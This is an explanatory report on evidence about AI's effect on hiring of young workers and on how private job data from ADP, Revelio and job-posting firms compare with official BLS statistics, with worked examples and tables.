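The Census Bureau's data aren't limited to employers that use ADP. Employers send quarterly wage records to state agencies, which pass them to the Bureau, and the Bureau links workers to employers (Beech). In the Census working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) uses tabulations from such linked records to follow hires of 22- to 24-year-olds by industry and state. The records omit occupations, so Tucker measures exposure to AI by industry. A receptionist at a software company therefore counts as exposed, while a programmer at a building firm mostly doesn't.

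Tucker finds that hiring of young people in the most exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed lower. After statistical adjustment, their employment there fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. Hiring of young people to replace departing staff also dropped abruptly after the release, relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. In some estimates, however, trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

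This is the best evidence of a break at ChatGPT's release, but hardly any employer could have replaced junior staff with AI by the end of 2022. Either companies stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, or something else reduced hiring at about the same time. Interest rates don't seem to fully explain the fall. Tucker estimates that they account for at most a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, and he doesn't find that they explain the sudden drop in hires.

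### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

Another way to look for an effect of AI is to compare firms that adopt it with firms that don't. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, updated May 2026) does this with Revelio's profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has posted at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", a role dedicated to putting generative AI to work inside the firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger find these jobs by searching postings for generative AI keywords and then using a language model to decide which ones fit the definition. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs in the data.

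Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had long been growing faster at adopters and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors inside each firm, which cancels out any shock that affects a firm's whole staff, also shows a drop of roughly 9%. Most of the drop came from reduced hiring, and junior departures fell too.

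A job ad for an integrator is an imperfect marker of AI adoption, because employees can use AI without their firm ever posting one. Counting such firms as non-adopters probably makes the measured effect too small. The measured effect could also be too large. A firm that had already decided to run a smaller, more experienced technical staff might advertise for an integrator and hire fewer juniors as parts of the same plan, even though AI didn't cause the plan. Large employers are also more likely to post at least one such job because they post more jobs overall.

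Timing is also a problem, because the decline starts in early 2023, before many of the adopters had posted their first integrator job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation, but say they can't test this directly. They also run a version that counts quarters from each firm's first posting. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after that posting and is 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference in the two years before. A general slump is a less likely explanation for this pattern, although the date of the first posting may not closely match when a firm started using AI.

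### How postings and employment can both be right

The New York Fed's gap in postings stopped growing after 2023, while the Stanford gap in employment was still growing in mid-2026. These findings are compatible because employment lags behind hiring, here by several years. For example, an exposed occupation might hire people only at 22 and keep them all at least until they turn 26. If it permanently cuts hiring from 25 people a year to 20, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 5 a year for four years, from 100 to 80.

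| Year | New hires | Workers aged 22–25 | Hires as share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| 1 | 20 | 95 | 21% |
| 2 | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| 3 | 20 | 85 | 24% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 25% |

Demand drops once, in year 1, but the number of young workers keeps falling until year 4. Meanwhile, the hiring rate returns to normal because hires are divided by a smaller number of workers. Tucker finds such a recovery in the hiring rate by early 2025.

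The example also weakens an argument that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A lasting cut in hiring in 2022 and 2023 would produce much the same widening, whatever caused the cut. If that is all that happened, the gap should stop growing by about 2027. Their partial answer is that the divergence also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where starting at 22 matters less.

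Junior postings and employment of young workers can also move differently. If employers fill junior positions with experienced 29-year-olds, employment at ages 22–25 falls even if the number of junior postings doesn't. An effect at a few firms can also be too small to see in national totals. A 9% loss of junior jobs at firms with 16% of employment is about 1.4% of all junior jobs, assuming that juniors are spread evenly across firms and that other firms don't hire them instead.

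The best-supported explanation for the fall in software postings is the end of the pandemic boom, and higher interest rates probably contributed. The fall began too early for AI to have started it. The evidence for an effect of AI is stronger for young workers, because neither interest rates nor overstaffing readily explains why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, or why they follow a firm's first integrator posting. Remote work is still a possible alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler, using profiles and postings, found that it accounts for much of the apparent link with AI, but the Stanford researchers couldn't reproduce this in ADP data.

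The size of AI's effect is much less certain than its direction. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed article, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also find a link between exposure and falling employment only among the young, and infer only a slight effect on overall unemployment. According to CIO Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. In their account, employers now require more of applicants for a first job, which would be an effect of AI even if it had replaced nobody.

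## How well private data represent the labor market

Revelio's profiles cover about two thirds of US workers, compared with 27% for the payroll survey and 0.03% for the household survey, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026). These coverage rates don't measure how representative each source is, meaning how closely the workers it includes resemble those it leaves out.

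### Why a small random sample can be the better guide

In an invented example, an economy has 100 workers, 40 in offices and 60 in manual jobs. Nearly all the office workers have an online profile, but only half of the manual workers do. Over a year, office jobs fall by 10% and manual jobs rise by 5%.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Profiles before | Profiles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 36 | 36 | 32.4 |
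| Manual | 60 | 63 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Total | 100 | 99 (−1%) | 66 | 63.9 (−3.2%) |

The profiles cover two thirds of workers, as Revelio's do, but they show a decline three times as large as the true one. Office workers are overrepresented, making up 40% of the workforce but 55% of the profiles. Weighting the profiles to official totals corrects this. Each office profile counts as 40/36 workers and each manual profile as 60/30, so the weighted number of office workers falls from 40 to 36 and the number of manual workers rises from 60 to 63. The total falls from 100 to 99, which is the true decline of 1%.

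The correction works only if workers without profiles fare like those with them. Suppose manual jobs grew by 5% among workers with profiles and not at all among the rest. The true total would then be 36 + 31.5 + 30 = 97.5, a fall of 2.5%, while the weighted profiles would still show a fall of 1%. Revelio Labs can't correct this error by weighting, because no official source counts manual workers by whether they have a profile. Such an error is plausible, since the company acknowledges that profiles are less likely to record exits into unemployment, retirement, caregiving or gig work.

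A random sample avoids the problem because having a profile doesn't affect who gets picked. If the same economy had 100 million workers, the estimated office share from a random sample of 10,000 would fall between 39% and 41% about 95% of the time. The estimate from profiles would be 55% even if there were 66 million of them. Unlike a random sample, a convenience sample doesn't become more accurate when more of the same kind of people are added.

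The payroll survey's raw sample doesn't match the economy either. Worksites with at least 1,000 employees have 29% of US jobs but 69% of the jobs in the sample, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*. Their share among ADP's clients is 24%, which is much closer to the national figure. But BLS deliberately oversamples large worksites and knows by how much, so it can correct the imbalance. ADP knows how big its clients are, but not how else they differ from firms that do their own payroll. Low response rates reduce BLS's advantage, since employers also choose whether to answer a survey. Still, BLS knows which employers didn't respond and can later look them up in unemployment insurance records.

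### Postings compared with vacancies and hires

Job postings represent the labor market well to the extent that the advertised jobs resemble the jobs employers fill. In an OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues (2024) compared Lightcast's data with official vacancy figures in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The regional mix matched considerably better than the mix of occupations or industries. The weaker match on occupations is a problem for research on AI, which mostly compares occupations.

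An earlier OECD paper, *Burning Glass Technologies' data use in policy-relevant analysis* (Cammeraat and Squicciarini, 2021), is more encouraging. It compared an earlier version of the same data with employment by occupation and found the data especially useful for high-skill jobs, where employers are more likely to recruit online. Many AI-exposed occupations are high-skill. The data are weaker for the comparison group, because less exposed jobs are often manual ones that employers fill without advertising online.

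The National Labor Exchange has published a similar check on its own postings. Its economist Marissa Hashizume compared 11.5 million expired postings with job changes in the household survey during 2025, as the LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* reports. Most of the 22 broad occupational groups had shares within two percentage points of each other, but three did not:

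| Occupational group | Share of postings | Share of job changes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 14% | 5% |
| Computer and mathematical | 7% | 4% |
| Construction and extraction | 2% | 6% |

Hospitals recruit heavily online, while builders often hire through union halls, subcontractors and word of mouth. Employers may also advertise one remote software job in dozens of states. The benchmark contains 183.8 million job changes, about three times the yearly number of hires that JOLTS implies. It probably includes more than moves into new jobs, so the shares are only a rough guide to hiring.

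A dataset that overrepresents computing jobs can inflate the national share of AI postings. Suppose half of computing postings and 3% of all others mention AI. The AI share is then 6.3% if computing makes up 7% of postings, but 4.9% if it makes up 4%.

Trends within an occupation are more reliable than comparisons of posting levels across occupations. If construction firms always advertise a third as many jobs as their hiring would suggest, growth in construction postings is still informative. The New York Fed's event study includes a constant for each occupation, which accounts for such fixed differences in level. It would not correct for a change in how employers recruit, which would distort the result.

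Using JOLTS data, the economist Steven Davis and colleagues found that establishments with no vacancies at the end of a month made over 40% of all hires in the next one. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren’t Jobs* cites this as a sign that hiring depends heavily on channels other than postings. But the figure is partly a result of JOLTS counting only the vacancies open at the end of each month. If an employer opens a job on the 3rd and fills it on the 20th, JOLTS never records the vacancy, but an online advertisement for the job would appear in Lightcast's data.

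Even a real vacancy can be assigned to the wrong occupation. Work Shift describes a test of four public models that assign occupations from job titles alone, including one that Work Shift contributors helped develop. The models chose the correct detailed code only 30% to 49% of the time. Revelio uses job descriptions and skills as well as titles, and publishes only broad occupational groups, both of which should reduce errors. Random misclassification would make exposed and unexposed occupations look more alike than they are.

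### Why a matching total proves little

Lightcast says that since 2013 it has captured, on average, 99.1% of the jobs that JOLTS counts. The total could be right even if the mix of jobs is badly wrong because, for example, too many health care postings could offset too few in construction. Lightcast warns that construction, food preparation, and arts and entertainment may be underrepresented.

The number of job postings also depends on how they are counted. Revelio counted 19.5 million active postings in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026). That is about 2.7 times the number of openings that JOLTS recorded in July.

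Revelio treats two postings as duplicates only if the company, role and city match, the dates they were online overlap to within two days, and the text is more than 80% similar. A remote job advertised in 20 cities can therefore count as 20 postings. If a hospital places two identical advertisements for two nurses in the same city, they may count as one. The first error overstates the number of jobs and the second understates it, but they don't necessarily cancel out within an occupation.

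Ghost jobs, which are postings that employers never fill, cause a similar problem. If their share is constant, they raise the number of postings but don't change the trend. But if their share grows, postings can hide a fall in demand. If employers post 80 real vacancies and 20 ghost jobs one year, then 70 and 30 the next, total postings stay at 100 while demand falls by an eighth. The estimate of ghost jobs that Beech cites comes from a single analysis, so it doesn't show whether their share is changing.

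Changes in the total number of postings are easier to confirm. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) shows that Indeed's postings closely followed official vacancies in six countries, including the US. The mix of jobs was harder to compare because Indeed sorts jobs by title, while many governments sort them by industry. The National Labor Exchange's research arm publishes monthly estimates of job openings that combine its own postings with JOLTS data.

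### How closely private job counts follow BLS

Chen Yeh, an economist at the Richmond Fed, compared private estimates of monthly job growth with BLS figures for the private sector from 2022 to 2025.

| | ADP | Revelio |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with BLS monthly changes | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Same direction as BLS | 90% of months | 90% of months |
| Within 50% of the BLS figure | 65% of months | 46% of months |
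| Within 25% of the BLS figure | 46% of months | 23% of months |
| Within 10% of the BLS figure | 17% of months | 4% of months |

The correlations partly reflect the long slowdown after the 2022 hiring boom, which all three series show. Matching the direction of the BLS figures was also easy while employment was growing almost every month. It became harder in the second half of 2025, when ADP reported losses for three months in which BLS reported gains. The largest gap was in April 2020, when BLS recorded a loss of 19.6 million jobs and ADP a loss of 6.1 million.

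In months with little job growth, the percentage errors make the private series look less accurate than they are. For October 2025, BLS estimated a gain of 1,000 private jobs and ADP estimated 47,000. ADP's estimate was 47 times as large, but the difference was about 0.03% of private employment. BLS often revises its own early estimates by more than that. Federal Reserve Board economist Decker (2026) calculates in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that the average revision between the first and third estimates in 2025 was 0.059% of private employment, or about 80,000 jobs.

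The annual benchmarking also doesn't show exactly what happened in each month. It resets the March employment level each year and spreads the correction evenly over the previous 11 months. If the survey wrongly showed a strong June and a weak July, that pattern largely stays in the published series. Yeh's test therefore measures agreement with BLS data, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

For Revelio, most of the test is also retrospective. Revelio launched its series in September 2025, so it used the job start and end dates on profiles to reconstruct nearly all of the months that Yeh examined. By 2025, most people who had changed jobs in 2022 had presumably updated their profiles, so Revelio's model of late updates had much less to predict. Revelio also knew the BLS figures for those months when it designed its method. Estimates published before the BLS figures are a harder test, but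 Revelio had produced only a handful by the end of 2025.

The same caution applies to Revelio Labs' statement that its revisions over the previous four years were about half the size of those in the payroll survey. Revelio published no estimates in those years, so the comparison must use simulated releases. It doesn't state in its methodology whether the simulations used only the profiles and weights available at the time. In the same document, Revelio gives its correlation with the payroll survey as 0.74 in one place and 0.80 in another, and ADP's as 0.70. Yeh finds a higher correlation for ADP than for Revelio, using a different period and only private-sector jobs. Even BLS's two surveys don't agree closely from month to month, with a correlation of 0.31 according to Revelio.

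### The 2025 shutdown and November 2026

The federal government shut down for 43 days from October 1, 2025, and BLS stopped publishing employment data. For September, ADP estimated a loss of 32,000 jobs and Revelio a gain of 60,000. ADP covers only private employers, while Revelio includes government, so the two could differ without either being wrong. But investors and policymakers had no official figure to compare them with. On November 20, BLS published its first estimate for September, a gain of 119,000. Revelio had also estimated a gain, but one about half as large.

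Private data remained available during the shutdown, but they offered no good substitute for the unemployment rate. Payroll companies and networking sites can't easily distinguish people who are unemployed from those who have stopped looking for work.

BLS and ADP data disagreed again in November 2026. The BLS figures come from Rosenberg (2026), *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November*, and the ADP figure comes from Kazin (2026), *Private sector added 76,000 jobs in November, below expectations, ADP says*.

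| Change in jobs | BLS | Revelio | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −6,000 | +37,600 | |
| Private sector | +6,000 | about +10,900 | +76,000 |
| Government | −12,000 | +26,700 | |
| Health care | +17,000 | +15,400 | |
| Construction | +8,000 | +6,700 | |
| Leisure and hospitality | −31,000 | −6,900 | |

Revelio's government and private categories don't exactly match those of BLS. Its government figure covers public administration, and its private figure covers everything else, which may include public schools and hospitals. Still, most of the gap between Revelio and BLS comes from government jobs. Outside government, Revelio was far closer to BLS than ADP was, whereas ADP was usually closer in Yeh's test. Although their private totals were similar, Revelio and BLS differed by 24,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality.

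It is too early to say which estimate was best. In the same release, BLS cut its September figure by 57,000 and its October figure by 21,000 (Gould, *A weakening labor market*). The September cut is larger than the gap between the BLS and Revelio estimates for November. ADP also lowered its October figure, to 67,000 from the 86,000 that Kazin (2026) reported a month earlier. The more complete QCEW counts for November should arrive around mid-2027, and BLS will benchmark the period in early 2028.

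### What private data add and what they borrow

Private data have advantages in speed and detail. ADP publishes a weekly estimate of private hiring, and Revelio breaks employment down every month by occupation, industry and state, a breakdown the payroll survey cannot provide. For studying AI's effect on a particular kind of office job, a timely estimate with some bias may be more useful than an unbiased one published a year later.

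Private companies can revise their data without explaining why. On November 17, 2026, ADP put hiring at 23,750 jobs a week for the four weeks to October 31. It also lowered its figure for the four weeks to October 24 by 500, to 19,250 jobs a week, and didn't explain the change, according to EconoTimes' *ADP Puts U.S. Private Hiring at 23,750 Jobs a Week* (2026). The revision was small, but users couldn't tell whether it came from new data or a new method. Private companies can also change their prices or stop sharing data without notice.

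BLS publishes its methods, estimates its sampling error, and rarely changes its definitions. Claudia Macaluso, who wrote the Richmond Fed's brief on the shutdown, notes that JOLTS has kept its 30-day rule for start dates since the early 2000s. The rule suits modern recruitment less well, but because it has stayed the same, a change in the count is more likely to reflect the economy than an update to a website's software.

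Private job counts also depend on BLS data for their weights and benchmarks. A six-week shutdown does little damage to weights that change once a year. A lasting decline in the quality of the official data would be more serious, because the private series would inherit the errors. Two private series might then agree with each other and with BLS even though all three were wrong.

### Repairing the payroll survey

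Decker argues that the payroll survey is more accurate than its reputation suggests. Since 2004, the annual correction to private employment has averaged 0.3% of jobs. Revisions to GDP averaged 0.7%. But 0.3% is about 400,000 jobs, which is a lot when employment is barely growing. Revelio estimates that the US added only 119,900 jobs in the year to November 2026.

The survey also depends on a forecast, because a new business can't enter the sample until at least a year after its first hire, and one that closes usually stops responding. BLS uses a model to estimate part of the net change in jobs from business openings and closures. In the year to March 2025, the model's forecasts made up more than 70% of the private job growth that BLS initially published. Unlike Revelio, BLS later publishes how far off its forecast was.

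The model accounted for only 14% of the 2025 annual revision, the largest since 2009, compared with an average of 82% of the large revisions in 2009, 2010 and 2012. The rest of the 2025 revision came mostly from employers who didn't respond, or whose answers differed from their administrative records. Decker concludes that the survey responses have become a less accurate guide.

Decker suggests several ways BLS could improve its estimates. It could enlarge the sample, though in 2015 it estimated that adding 85,000 employer accounts would cost $16 million a year. It could use tax withholding records, as Australia's statistics agency has done, or the national directory of new hires, to which employers must report within 20 days. It could also adjust its estimates every quarter with the QCEW instead of waiting for the annual benchmark. BLS studied quarterly benchmarking for years but stopped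 in 2021 because of technical problems. Decker thinks a model that makes smaller adjustments might avoid them.

Payroll companies could also help. Decker's rough estimate is that ADP, Paychex and UKG together cover between a quarter and a third of private employment. He proposes that they give BLS their underlying records rather than finished indexes, so that BLS could combine the companies' data using one method and check the result against the QCEW. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Board have already used one payroll company's records to build indexes that help predict BLS's annual revisions.

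### Official plans to measure AI

BLS plans to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). People already account for 24 hours of their time in this survey, so the answers could show which workers use AI and for what tasks, but not whether an employer hired fewer people as a result. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed adding three AI questions to the monthly household survey. This would come closer to measuring the effect on jobs, because researchers could link a person's AI use to later changes in employment, hours and pay.

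*The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), a bill in Congress, would put quarterly questions on AI in the Census Bureau's business survey for ten years and create an annual report on AI and the workforce. It would also write JOLTS into law, making the survey harder to abolish. Kelly's summary doesn't mention adding occupations to JOLTS.

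The Department of Labor is also turning to private data. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that the department has agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon to share information on how businesses use AI, and that it promises to publish the findings. These companies can see usage that no survey records. But their customers are another convenience sample, and the companies have a commercial interest in what the data show about AI and jobs.
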